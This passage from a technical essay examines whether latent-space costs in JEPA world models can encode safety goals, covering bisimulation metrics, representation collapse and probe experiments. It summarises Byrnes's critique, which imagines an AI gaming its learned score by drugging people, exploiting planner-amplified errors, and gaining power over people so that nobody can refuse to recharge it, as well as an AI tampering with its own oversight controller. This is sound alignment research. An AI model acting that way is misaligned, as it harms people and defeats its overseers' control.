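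Adding the missing attribute may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same model and finds conditions under which an objective can be catastrophic even though it covers everything people care about. In a one-dimensional example, the state that the objective ranks highest is the one people rank lowest. With h in the embedding, the cost can favour the empty aisle, but only if it gives h the right sign and enough weight.

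### Goals defined inside a model

The philosophical form of the sceptics' argument is older than JEPA. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents whose goals refer to the contents of their own model of the world, or ontology. One example is an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, a goal that refers to the movement of atoms. If quantum mechanics replaces the agent's physics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds to an atom. In that case the goal no longer has a definite meaning, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

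Defining the goal over sensor readings avoids the crisis, since the possible readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected this because the builders care about changes in the environment, and a signal that the agent processes is only a proxy for them. A latent cost depends on a learned model, so it is open to the crisis, but unlike the physicist's goal, it does not name objects in the world.

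De Blanc also proposed a repair that translates states of the new model into states of the old one and applies the original goal to the translation. An algorithm searches for the translation that best preserves the effects of actions and the predicted sensor readings. In the test case, an agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which has four positions in the old model and five in the new one. The best translation from ten runs matched the old right-hand end to the new one, as most people would.

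This was an easy case, because the agent could see when it was at either end. The translation divided the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third. Had the goal been the second position, the agent would have given the middle of the longer corridor about half the value of success. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it was not practical for large models. It also started from a model that a programmer could read, which an embedding of 192 unlabelled numbers is not. (Retraining an encoder raises a practical version of the same problem.)

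John Wentworth describes a similar difficulty with human values in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). A latent variable here is anything a model infers instead of observing directly, and people's models contain many of them, such as trees, cars, and other people's happiness. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, so their values are a function of latent variables in their own models. But they want those values satisfied in the world. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, if anything, those variables correspond to, and how a machine could aim at that.

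Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person marks down worlds whose pictures include mass graves, but misses killings that the pictures don't show. The AI may learn from this that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news. A goal photograph carries the same risk on a small scale. It is good evidence of what a user wants, but a robot could also match it by sweeping the dishes onto the floor, outside the picture.

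An AI that adopts the person's model of the world inherits that model's mistakes, but the AI's own model may not include the things the person values. Wentworth doubts that every case has a solution, since somebody might value the happiness of ghosts. But the word "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and helps with prediction, so a very different mind could find it too. This gives some reason for optimism about training by prediction, at least for objects as conspicuous as tables and cups.

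### Byrnes's critique of the cost module

The most detailed criticism of LeCun's proposal is Byrnes (2023), *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. It starts with the social drives, which the 2022 position paper describes in only a few phrases and does not explain how to compute.

Byrnes therefore guessed at an implementation. Human raters would watch video from the robot's camera and score each frame on five questions, such as whether nearby people are experiencing joy and whether anyone is in pain. A network would learn to predict a weighted average of the scores. The engineers would then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

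The first objection is that an AI could score well without producing a good outcome. It could strap people into beds and keep them on heroin until they praised it continually, and it would still score well on all five questions. Byrnes presents this as one of many possible failures, not as a forecast.

The second concerns generalisation. The network has to score situations unlike any the raters saw, and the critic has to judge plans unlike any the AI has tried. Errors are likely in both cases, and the planner's search makes them worse. Suppose 9,000 candidate plans are equally good and their estimated costs have independent, normally distributed errors. The lowest estimate will on average be about 3.8 standard deviations too low, and the planner will pick that plan because of its error. Real candidates resemble one another, so the figure is only an illustration, but a wider search generally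 finds larger errors. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that gives good scores to films of happy people and edits them until some odd texture produces an extraordinarily good score.

A third objection applies even to cost terms that engineers can specify exactly. An AI built to keep its battery charged has a reason to gain power over the people around it, so that nobody can refuse to recharge it. This requires an AI that can reason about people's intentions, which is far beyond LeWM.

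A commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module takes latents as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that he had thought of this but left it out for simplicity, and that both generalisation problems remain, although the first might become less severe. Labelling could become harder, because the latents also reflect how the AI is interpreting a scene. If someone is physically comfortable but distressed, the right label may depend on whether the AI is representing the comfort or the distress, and raters can't tell that from a list of numbers. Byrnes also asked how an immutable cost could work on latents that keep changing. Another commenter suggested training a learned head on a video predictor's embeddings with a modest number of labels. Byrnes considered this standard practice and thought it did not solve the hard problems.

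The critique's stronger claim is that an AI built on the proposal as written would almost certainly become lethally hostile. This depends on a guess about the missing details and on abilities that current latent planners lack. The weaker claim is that nobody has written down a cost that would give strong reason to expect a highly capable AI to behave well. This claim is much easier to defend, and the guardrails researchers have built so far, for joint angles, height limits and parked vehicles, don't contradict it.

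### Leventov's reply

Roman Leventov, who had commented on the critique, published a longer reply in May 2023, arguing that a modified form of LeCun's architecture might be made safe. He thought a mixture of selfish and social drives could even be useful, since a completely obedient robot would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

The most concrete modification is an "Altruism Controller", a module that would track how much the social and self-interested terms usually contribute to the cost in each kind of situation. For example, saving battery power may reasonably dominate the plan for a single arm movement, but other people's well-being should dominate the plan for a day. If the self-interested terms contributed unusually heavily to a plan's cost, the controller would make the system replan at a higher level. Leventov also proposed adding components to the critic that would check plans against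 ethics, epistemology and the sciences. In the comments on Byrnes's post, he suggested training networks to translate the world model's states into readable text, and updating the world model slowly enough that people could still understand it.

Leventov acknowledged that the controller might fail or the AI might tamper with it, and that the responses to the search for errors were not solutions. He noted that people disagree about ethics and that it was unclear whether a network could learn such disciplines from examples. He thought the plan would need so much new science that other AI systems would probably have to help produce it. Byrnes answered that even if one person's opinions settled every disagreement, it would still be unclear what code to write.

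The reply partly answers the charge that nothing could catch a selfish plan, but it doesn't answer the shared-embedding argument. The Altruism Controller compares cost terms computed from embeddings. In the warehouse, both plans have the same social cost, so nothing triggers the controller. Translating the embedding into text doesn't help either, because the same embedding can produce only the same description, which will either omit the person or mention one whether or not anybody is there.

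A later proposal by Leventov comes closer to an answer. It drops the cost module and trains the representation of each plan together with an explanation written by a language model. If the explanations mentioned people in the aisle, training would push the representation to include them. But the proposal abandons the assumption that prediction alone will produce an adequate latent space. Leventov thought the approach worthwhile only under a combination of assumptions he considered rather unlikely.

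The argument holds only for outcomes that the encoder maps to the same embedding. A latent cost can't rank one of these outcomes above another, and neither can anything else computed from that embedding. For outcomes with different embeddings, a latent cost can specify a goal in the world as well as many hand-written objectives do. Developers can check whether the encoder distinguishes any feature they think of by comparing scenes that differ only in that feature, as the maze experiment did with its block. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* describes the harder case as one of "unknown unknowns", in which a relevant quantity is missing from the learned state and nobody has thought to look for it.

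## The case for shaping the representation around the task

The warehouse robot fails because its encoder gives one embedding to two situations that call for different actions. Researchers who hold the third view of latent costs think training can prevent this by using information about the task, usually rewards, to teach the encoder which states it has to separate and which it can merge. Training on prediction alone does not teach this. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) notes that when a planner minimises the distance to a goal, accurate prediction "need not imply correct relative ordering".

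The theory behind this view comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent receives a numerical reward at every step. The value of a state, V\*(s), is the largest total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. In this total, each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, with γ slightly below 1.

### Bisimulation metrics

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. This definition is too strict for models with estimated numbers, because a tiny change in one reward makes two states count as entirely different. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2004), therefore replaced it with a distance. In its usual form, the bisimulation metric is

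d(s, s′) = max_a [ (1 − c) · |R(s,a) − R(s′,a)| + c · W(P(·|s,a), P(·|s′,a)) ]

where R(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s, P(·|s,a) is the probability distribution over next states, and c is a weight between 0 and 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort it takes to rearrange one distribution into the other. The cost of moving probability from one state to another is the distance d between them, so d appears on both sides of the equation. Starting from zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly leads to the solution.

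If c is at least γ, the metric limits how much the values of two states can differ:

|V\*(s) − V\*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′) / (1 − c).

This bound gives a reason to use distance as a cost. Suppose the distances between embeddings equal d, and the goal state has the highest value. If a plan ends within 0.01 of the goal, the value of its final state is at most 0.01/(1 − c) below the goal's. But two states can be far apart and equally good, so when two outcomes are both far from the goal, the bound doesn't guarantee that the nearer one is better.

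### Two states at the mouth of an aisle

Suppose the warehouse robot stands at the mouth of an aisle that is either empty or has a person in it. It can go in or wait, and it earns these rewards:

| State | Go | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Empty aisle | 1 | 0.5 |
| Person in the aisle | 0 | 0.5 |

After either action the robot moves on to another aisle, where the chance of meeting a person is the same whatever happened at this one. The two states therefore have identical futures, and W is zero. The rewards differ by 1 for going and by 0 for waiting, and the formula takes the larger difference. With c = 0.9,

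d = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

The bound allows the two values to differ by up to 1, and they actually differ by 0.5. An encoder that reproduces this metric can't give both states the same embedding. If two aisles differed only in wall colour, both terms would be zero and the encoder should merge them.

The metric also separates states before the difference between them affects the reward. Suppose that one step earlier the robot can already see the person but has no choice to make and earns nothing. The two states then have equal rewards, but they lead with certainty to states that are 0.1 apart, so their distance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The encoder must therefore represent the person before the robot arrives. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, analyses a similar case, in which one unpredictable bit determines which action earns the reward,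 and puts the distance at 1 with full weight on the reward.

### From the metric to a training loss

Ferns and colleagues computed distances between all pairs of states, which is feasible for a small grid but not for camera images. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, instead trained an encoder φ together with a small model of the task, using two losses:

- the reward loss, |R(s,a) − R̄(φ(s),a)|, where R̄ predicts the reward from the embedding
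- the transition loss, W(φP(·|s,a), P̄(·|φ(s),a)), where P̄ predicts the next embedding

The transition loss resembles the prediction term in LeWM. The reward loss is the addition, and it makes a direct answer to the shared-embedding argument possible. Let L_R and L_P be the largest values of the two losses over all states and actions, and let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. If the model's estimate of that value changes by at most K per unit of latent distance, then

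|Q(s₁,a) − Q(s₂,a)| ≤ K · ‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ + 2(L_R + γK·L_P) / (1 − γ).

When both losses are zero, two states with different values can't share an embedding.

In practice, training reduces average losses, not the largest ones. Gelada and colleagues proved a second bound that uses average losses, but its error term is inversely proportional to how often the policy visits each state. If a state comes up once in 10,000 steps, the bound multiplies the average loss by 10,000. Many dangerous situations are at least this rare, so the guarantee is weakest in the situations a guardrail is meant to handle.

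Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, made the metric itself the training target. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control, takes pairs of states and minimises

J = ( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ · W₂(P̂_i, P̂_j) )²

where z_i and z_j are the embeddings, r_i and r_j the rewards, and P̂_i and P̂_j the predicted distributions of the next embedding. W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute for Gaussians. On simulated robots with plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs images generally did best. When Zhang and colleagues played unrelated videos behind the robots, theirs did substantially better than the alternatives. In a motorway simulation it drove 179 metres on average, compared with 107 for DeepMDP and 123 for an agent without a separate representation loss,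 although its crashes were more violent than DeepMDP's.

This loss compares the rewards the current policy earns, because taking the maximum over all actions is impractical for images and continuous movements. The change can remove distinctions that matter. A robot that always waits earns 0.5 at both aisles, so the distance between them under that policy is zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that the conventional metric can't represent some distinctions, in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They blamed an imprecise definition of the reward gap and proposed a measure that compares state-action pairs. They also objected to fixed weights on rewards and futures, since the importance of each varies between tasks and during training.

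### JEPA-Bisim

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, brought the idea to goal-image planning in February 2026. They started from DINO-WM, the planner built on frozen DINOv2 features, which they found to be sensitive to backgrounds. A background that hardly changes is easy to predict, so a JEPA can lower its loss by encoding it. Toso and colleagues added a second encoder that reduces each of DINOv2's 196 patch embeddings from 384 numbers to 32. They trained it with a prediction loss and a bisimulation loss,

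( ‖w − w′‖ − γ · ‖T(w,a) − T(w′,a′)‖ )²

where w and w′ are the new embeddings of two states and T is the predictor. The planner still minimises the squared distance to the goal embedding.

The system was tested in PointMaze, where a ball has to roll to a target, and the scene's appearance changed only at test time. One comparison model was DINO-WM retrained with random backgrounds in 40% of its data. Each success rate comes from 50 problems.

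| Scene | DINO-WM | DINO-WM with random backgrounds | JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Slight change | 72% | 82% | 80% |
| Colour gradient | 60% | 82% | 76% |
| Large colour change | 56% | 68% | 86% |
| Large colour gradient | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Moving coloured dots | 78% | 82% | 82% |

JEPA-Bisim held up much better than DINO-WM when the colours changed a lot. Random backgrounds worked about as well as JEPA-Bisim when the changes were mild. On Push-T, with only 1,000 training samples, JEPA-Bisim solved fewer problems than DINO-WM in the familiar scene (36% against 48%) but more on average across the five altered ones (about 33% against 25%). The benefit also depended on the pretrained features. A version with an encoder trained from scratch lost an average of 29% of its success rate when the maze's appearance changed.

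However, the bisimulation loss in JEPA-Bisim contains no reward. Toso and colleagues left reward out because it would tie the model to particular tasks, and they argue that similar transitions are enough to identify equivalent states. Leaving it out removes the part of the metric that separated the two aisles. In *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) proved that the largest distance under a policy's metric is at most a constant times the largest difference in reward. With no reward differences, every distance is zero, so all states belong at the same point.

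JEPA-Bisim avoids that outcome with a separate penalty that keeps the embeddings spread out. The penalty exempts the direction in which the embeddings vary most, because Toso and colleagues observed that this direction mainly reflects the background in their maze. So what the encoder keeps depends on prediction, the penalty and the designers' judgement about what is irrelevant. Toso and colleagues' theoretical bound on differences in planning cost also uses the metric without rewards, and it grows linearly with the number of planning steps.

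The moving dots never touch the ball or change its motion, so a good encoder for this task ignores them. A person in a warehouse aisle doesn't affect a robot's motion before a collision either, so an encoder trained this way could ignore the person too. JEPA-Bisim's results are good evidence that this kind of training can remove distractions, but they don't show that it keeps everything that matters.

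### The reward has to come from somewhere

A more basic objection to training the encoder on a reward is that goal images were meant to spare people from writing one. If developers already had a reward that captured everything important, a planner could use it directly. But training an encoder on an incomplete reward only moves the reward's omissions from the cost to the encoder.

The objection is right that designers must still specify what matters, but the reward can be useful anyway. In the motorway simulation, the reward depended on the force of each collision, which the simulator could measure, while the agent drove from camera images. Training can therefore use measurements that won't be available later. The reward also doesn't have to rank outcomes correctly to teach the encoder which features to keep. Zhang and colleagues proved that an encoder matching the metric retains information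 about everything that causally affects the reward, and can serve any new reward that depends only on those factors. An encoder trained for a walking robot also supported learning to stand and to run. Those later agents learned from new rewards, whereas a planner that minimises latent distance would inherit the weight that the old reward gave to each factor.

The same theorem shows where the method fails. Zhang and colleagues note that a representation learned for walking won't transfer to picking up objects, because it will leave out the objects. In the motorway experiment, they treated the difference between a dark wall, a bright car and a truck as irrelevant. That is reasonable if the reward penalises only the force of impact. But if somebody later adds a guardrail that penalises hitting an occupied car more than hitting a wall, the encoder may be unable to distinguish the two. LeCun's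 proposal depends on being able to add guardrails without retraining, and a reward-shaped encoder can prevent this. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that removing information that seems unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in new situations.

Mistakes in the training reward also change the distances. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong bounded the error in a state's estimated value after merging states with nearby embeddings. In their bound, the largest reward error has a coefficient of

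2 / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)),

which is 200 when γ and c are both 0.9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 10, so a reward error of 0.05 is enough to make the guarantee uninformative. This is a worst case, and typical errors should do less damage. An omission can be more serious. If the reward for entering an aisle is 1 whether or not somebody is there, the distance between the two aisle states is zero, and a successful training run merges them. An encoder trained only to predict might have kept some trace of the person.

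Safety rewards pose another difficulty because accidents are rare, so most of the training data carries the same reward. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tested a pole-balancing task with the range of rewarded angles narrowed to 1% of its usual size. Deep Bisimulation for Control struggled, while a standard agent without the metric solved the task. Limiting the size of the embeddings fixed this case. For harder cases, they added a reward for exploring and a loss that trains the embedding to predict which action the agent took. This loss preserves information about what the agent can control, which wouldn't include the person in the aisle.

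### A few labels, or several tasks

Supporters of task shaping can reply that the reward need not be complete or available at every step. In a toy environment, Pendharkar found that reward labels on 2% of the recorded steps were enough for an encoder to retain a relevant feature that it discarded when trained on prediction alone. If the same holds for real cameras, people could label a modest number of dangerous situations and leave the rest of the training to prediction. The labels would still have to cover the relevant danger, and Pendharkar's environment had only one feature to recover.

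Training on several tasks at once could preserve the features that later goals need. If one reward depends on the robot's position, another on the objects it carries and a third on the people nearby, an encoder that supports all three has to keep all of these features. Zhang and colleagues' theorem suggests that it would then support new goals that depend on any combination of them. However, their experiment tested only standing and running after training on walking, and these tasks are closely related. An encoder trained on several tasks would also have to keep more features, so it would ignore fewer distractions.

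## Whether collapse can be ruled out

Training an encoder only for prediction doesn't require it to separate different situations, whereas training with labels or rewards can. An encoder that gives every image the same embedding, k, makes every prediction perfect. The goal image's embedding is also k, so the planner's cost is ‖k − k‖² = 0 for every plan and every goal. All 300 candidate plans tie, and the robot's actions depend only on which plans the search sampled.

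This is total collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025), the paper that introduced SIGReg, distinguishes it from dimensional collapse, in which the embeddings differ but occupy only a low-dimensional part of the latent space. In partial collapse, the embeddings can vary in many directions but do not encode a particular feature, such as the position of one object.

### How the cost can fall while the world stays the same

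Training can also shrink the embeddings without making them identical. Suppose a predicted outcome lies at a distance of 2 from the goal embedding, giving a squared-distance cost of 4. If further training divides every embedding by ten, the distance falls to 0.2 and the cost to 0.04, even though the physical outcome is the same. The prediction error also falls a hundredfold, so the model appears to have improved.

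If the representation shrinks evenly, the planner still ranks its candidates in the same order, but any rule that depends on the size of the cost fails. A robot that stops once the cost is below 0.1 would stop with the cup still on the table, and a guardrail cost that didn't shrink would count a hundred times as much relative to the goal cost. Uneven shrinking does more harm. If training shrinks only the directions that record the cup, plans that leave it on the table score about as well as plans that remove it.

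Whether a latent cost can cause collapse depends on what the optimiser can change. LeWM's prediction loss and planning cost are both squared distances between a predicted embedding and a target. In training, gradients reach the encoder through both the prediction and the target, so the encoder can lower the loss by moving the two together. In planning, the weights are fixed, and the search can lower the cost only by choosing actions with a different predicted outcome. A latent cost therefore can't collapse a frozen encoder, however long the search runs, although any earlier collapse still affects planning. Collapse becomes a risk again if engineers train the encoder on the goal distance, because moving two embeddings together is easier than completing the task.

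### Target networks, VICReg and frozen encoders

Many JEPAs, including the image model I-JEPA and the video model V-JEPA, use two copies of the encoder. Training adjusts the first copy so that predictions based on its embeddings match the output of the second, the target network. The target network's weights slowly follow those of the first copy as a moving average. No gradient passes into the target network, so training can't reduce the error by pulling the target towards the prediction.

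This usually works, but the loss doesn't rule out collapse, because two constant encoders would still have zero error. Maes and colleagues note that the procedure does not, in general, minimise any well-defined objective, which makes it hard to prove where training will end up. According to *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026), the procedure also gives no explicit control over how the embeddings are distributed.

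VICReg penalises collapse directly. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, added two terms to the loss, which for a batch of embeddings with d entries each are

v = (1/d) Σ_j max(0, 1 − √(Var(z_j) + ε)) and c = (1/d) Σ_{i≠j} Cov(z_i, z_j)²

where z_j is the j-th entry across the batch and ε is 0.0001. If the tenfold shrink takes every entry's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, v rises from zero to about 0.9. The covariance term c stops the encoder from satisfying v with 192 copies of the same number.

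*Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) shows that if both penalties are zero on a training batch, neither total nor dimensional collapse has occurred on that batch. But giving the variance term a positive weight λ_v does not by itself prevent collapse. A constant encoder predicts perfectly and incurs a penalty of only about 0.99 λ_v, so it remains the best solution unless some useful encoder has a lower total loss.

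A frozen pretrained encoder, as in DINO-WM, can't collapse during the world model's training because the prediction loss can't alter it. This is the firmest guarantee of the three, but it covers only the new training run. The encoder's earlier training needed its own protection against collapse, for which DINOv2 used a slowly updated network. Maes and colleagues also object that freezing the encoder limits the planner to what the encoder already represents.

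### How SIGReg works

VICReg controls variances and covariances, which very different distributions can share. Balestriero and LeCun give the example of points arranged in an X, which have the same covariance matrix as a round Gaussian cloud. SIGReg is meant to control the whole shape of the distribution.

1. Draw random directions in the latent space, 1,024 of them in LeWM. Each is a vector u of length one.
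2. Project every embedding in the batch onto u, which gives one number per embedding, h = u·z.
3. Measure how far these N numbers are from a standard Gaussian with the Epps–Pulley test, T = N ∫ |φ̂(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt. Here φ̂(t) is the average of e^(ith) over the batch, e^(−t²/2) is the value for a perfect Gaussian, and w(t) is a weight that keeps the integral finite.
4. Average T over all the directions. The next step draws new ones.

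The function φ̂ estimates the characteristic function, which determines a distribution completely. The characteristic function of the full embedding z at a vector v is the average of e^(iv·z). Any v is a length t times a direction u, so this equals the average of e^(it(u·z)), which is the characteristic function of the projection onto u, evaluated at t. The projections in all directions therefore determine the distribution of the embeddings, a result known as the Cramér–Wold theorem, so testing one direction at a time can be enough. A constant encoder fails the test in every direction. If every projection is a standard Gaussian, the embeddings must form an isotropic Gaussian, which rules out both total and dimensional collapse.

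On this basis Balestriero and LeCun write that their method eliminates collapse "by construction". The theorem requires testing every direction on the true distribution, but training tests a limited number of directions on a finite batch. For M directions they prove an error bound that shrinks as M^(−2α/(K−1)), where K is the size of the embedding and α measures how smooth its distribution is. With K = 192 and α = 1, doubling the number of directions tightens the bound by only 0.7%. They argue that real embeddings are much smoother than that, and that drawing new directions at each step increases the total number tested over a training run. In a test with 512 dimensions, 16 new directions per step were enough to find and repair two badly distributed dimensions. They also trained about 50 network designs on a ten-class image set without adjusting the method, and all reached 91.5% to 95% accuracy,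 which a collapsed encoder could not do.

### What SIGReg can miss

SIGReg is weakest when the embeddings have already collapsed. When embeddings are close to zero, the push on each is roughly proportional to its distance from zero, so it weakens as they get closer. *VISReg* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) confirmed this in a simulation and proposed a replacement that controls scale and shape separately. Its scale term is (1 − σ)², where σ is an embedding entry's standard deviation, and its push stays at full strength as σ approaches zero.

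Dimensional collapse can also go undetected. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) generated batches of 256 64-dimensional embeddings, confined them to a subspace, and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. Every batch that spanned 48 dimensions passed the test, as did 90% of those that spanned only 32. Using larger batches helped detect the collapse, but using more directions did not.

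Their explanation is that a collapsed batch has more variance in some directions than in others, but a small batch also has such differences by chance. If embeddings are spread evenly over r of d dimensions, the variance of a projection has a relative variance across directions of 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)). Chance adds about 2/N in a batch of N. With d = 64 and r = 48, collapse contributes 0.010. Chance contributes 0.008 in a batch of 256, which is hard to tell apart from the effect of collapse, and 0.002 in a batch of 1,024.

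Das and Chaudhari found the same weakness in a trained image encoder. They used the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

where the λ_i are the variances along the principal directions of the embeddings. It is 64 if the variance is equal in 64 directions and 1 if it all lies in one. With SIGReg, the ratio was 22.6 out of 64 after 40 passes through the data and 40.0 after 200. An encoder that effectively uses 40 dimensions can still be a good one, and Das and Chaudhari argue that useful features shouldn't be isotropic anyway. But the result does mean that training with SIGReg need not produce the distribution on which the guarantee depends.

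Even a perfect match to an isotropic Gaussian would not rule out partial collapse. SIGReg constrains the distribution of the pooled embeddings, but not which image gets which embedding. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026), which studies text, gives a construction in which the pooled embeddings approach an isotropic Gaussian while the context embedding loses all information about the target it should predict.

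### Two balls

*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio et al., 2026) reports a simple task where this gap ruins planning. A white ball bounces around the screen by itself, and a red ball moves only in response to the agent's actions. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one.

Zhu and colleagues trained a small version of LeWM with SIGReg on this task. For pairs of frames, they compared the distance between the embeddings with the distance between each ball's positions in the two frames. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red one. The cost therefore partly measured whether the white ball, which the agent couldn't control, was in the right place. The agent succeeded in 1.1% of attempts with four-step plans.

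They call such an encoder lazy rather than collapsed, because its embeddings vary widely but record only what is needed to keep the prediction loss low. Replacing SIGReg with VISReg did not fix the problem. Adding a small network that had to recover the objects' positions and sizes from the embedding during training raised the planner's success rate to 92.4% and the red ball's correlation to 0.43, although the planner still minimised plain latent distance. This is good evidence that the task has to shape the representation, but the labels came from a simulator and identified the objects that mattered.

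A correlation near zero doesn't prove that information has been lost, because the encoder could record a position in a way that hardly affects latent distances. In the same experiments, LeWM's correlations on Reacher and OGBench-Cube were 0.01 and 0.02, yet it solved 84.8% and 66.4% of the problems. The low correlation for the two balls is convincing evidence of lost information because planning failed too.

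### MotionJEPA

Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, looked for the missing information itself. They built three simple video games and trained probes, separate networks that try to read one quantity from the frozen embeddings. An error of 1 means that the probe does no better than always guessing the average. Each game's state has only six to eight numbers, leaving aside velocities, so a 192-number embedding has ample room. In Pong, a version of the table-tennis game, the errors were:

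| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random weights | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWM, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWM, tuned for Pong | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

Even a random network's output retains much of the information about the ball and the bats, but LeWM's training removed it. Karmann and colleagues call this temporal feature collapse, in which slow or static features such as the scoreboard displace moving ones. They tracked it during training on Dino, a game about a jumping dinosaur. The error for the dinosaur's position fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 steps, then rose back to 1 by step 20,000 and stayed there, with no sign of the collapse in the training loss.

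Tuning LeWM's settings helped in Pong but not in Golf, the hardest of the three games, where the average error went from 0.763 to 0.760. MotionJEPA adds a second encoder, which receives the difference between consecutive frames. The model has to predict this encoder's output from the embeddings of the two frames, so those embeddings must record what changed. With the same set of weights throughout, every probe error was at most 0.1 in all the games. The objective still favours things that change visibly from frame to frame over things that don't, such as a person standing still in an aisle.

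Karmann and colleagues replaced the plain backgrounds of LeWM's four test environments with a wood texture that stayed fixed within each recording but differed between recordings. Retrained on these images, LeWM solved 4.0% of planning problems in Push-T and 20.4% on average across the four environments, while MotionJEPA solved 78.4% in Push-T and 81.8% on average.

### Distractors at the edge of the picture

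In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) found a similar failure when they added moving distractors in both training and testing. The distractors were two coloured rectangles that slid along the edge of the image without covering anything the task required. LeWM's success rate was 1% on Push-T and 33% in TwoRoom. They also measured the participation ratio on Reacher, using 256 frames. An exact isotropic Gaussian in 192 dimensions would score about 110 on a sample of that size.

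| Model on Reacher | PR, plain | Success, plain | PR, distractors | Success, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 48.2 | 86% | 2.24 | 7% |
| SMWM | 3.71 | 66% | 1.0 | 10% |
| CF-JEPA | 42.3 | 61% | 12.9 | 48% |

The Sensorimotor World Model (SMWM) prevents collapse without a SIGReg term by having a network predict the agent's action from two consecutive embeddings. A constant encoder would make that prediction impossible.

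LeWM's fall to 2.24 is dimensional collapse in a model trained with SIGReg. Small batches don't explain it. By Das and Chaudhari's formula, an embedding with this ratio would produce a signal of 0.87, against chance variation of 0.016 in the batches of 128 that Byrd and colleagues used. The penalty should therefore have been clearly elevated, yet training still ended in the collapsed state. SIGReg is one weighted term in the summed loss, so a low enough prediction error can outweigh it, as with VICReg's variance term. SIGReg's weak correction near collapse may also have contributed. Byrd and colleagues did not test either explanation.

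CF-JEPA keeps SIGReg but divides the embedding into 128 numbers for what the agent's actions affect and 64 for everything else. A network is trained to predict the action from the first group, and a penalty applies if the action can also be predicted from the second. The planner's cost uses only the first group. This kept success at 87% on Push-T and 95% in TwoRoom with two rectangles. However, CF-JEPA did worse than LeWM on plain versions of Reacher and Push-T, and Byrd and colleagues tuned one loss weight separately for each task.

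The design assumes that things the agent can't control never affect the things it can control. Byrd and colleagues give the example of a person working next to the robot, which would break this assumption. In the warehouse, the person in the aisle would be represented in the 64 numbers that the cost ignores. Even a successful CF-JEPA would therefore leave the person out of the cost, just as the encoder that kept only the robot's position did.

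### Which measurements reveal collapse

Total collapse is close to solved in practice. Freezing the encoder prevents the world model's training from causing it, and LeWM and related models train on ordinary data without collapsing. Total collapse is also easy to notice, because unrelated images get the same embedding.

Dimensional collapse can happen despite SIGReg. The participation ratio detects it if the sample is large compared with the embedding dimension, but a low ratio is not necessarily a fault. On plain Reacher, SMWM solved 66% of the problems with a ratio of 3.71, a plausible value for an arm with two joints. A sharp fall after a change in the training data, such as LeWM's from 48.2 to 2.24, is more informative than any fixed threshold.

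None of these methods rules out partial collapse, and no penalty on the pooled distribution can, because it doesn't refer to any particular feature. The training loss didn't reveal partial collapse in Karmann and colleagues' games. Success rates can also fail to reveal it. On OGBench-Cube, Byrd and colleagues found that the success rate didn't change even when the camera was turned so that the robot was out of frame, because the robot's controller could carry out the task from the goal embedding alone.

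The most direct check is to train a probe for each feature that matters and compare it with a probe on an untrained copy of the same encoder. If the probe on the untrained copy does better, training has removed the feature. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and planning also requires the cost to respond to it. Developers can test that response with paired scenes like those in the maze experiment, by measuring how much the latent distance to the goal changes within each pair.

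## Whether encoders keep the details that safety depends on

Partial collapse matters most when the missing feature is a hazard. Several experiments from 2026 examine which features a prediction objective leaves out. Hazards often resemble these features because they can be small in the image, fast-moving and hard to predict.

### Unpredictable does not mean irrelevant

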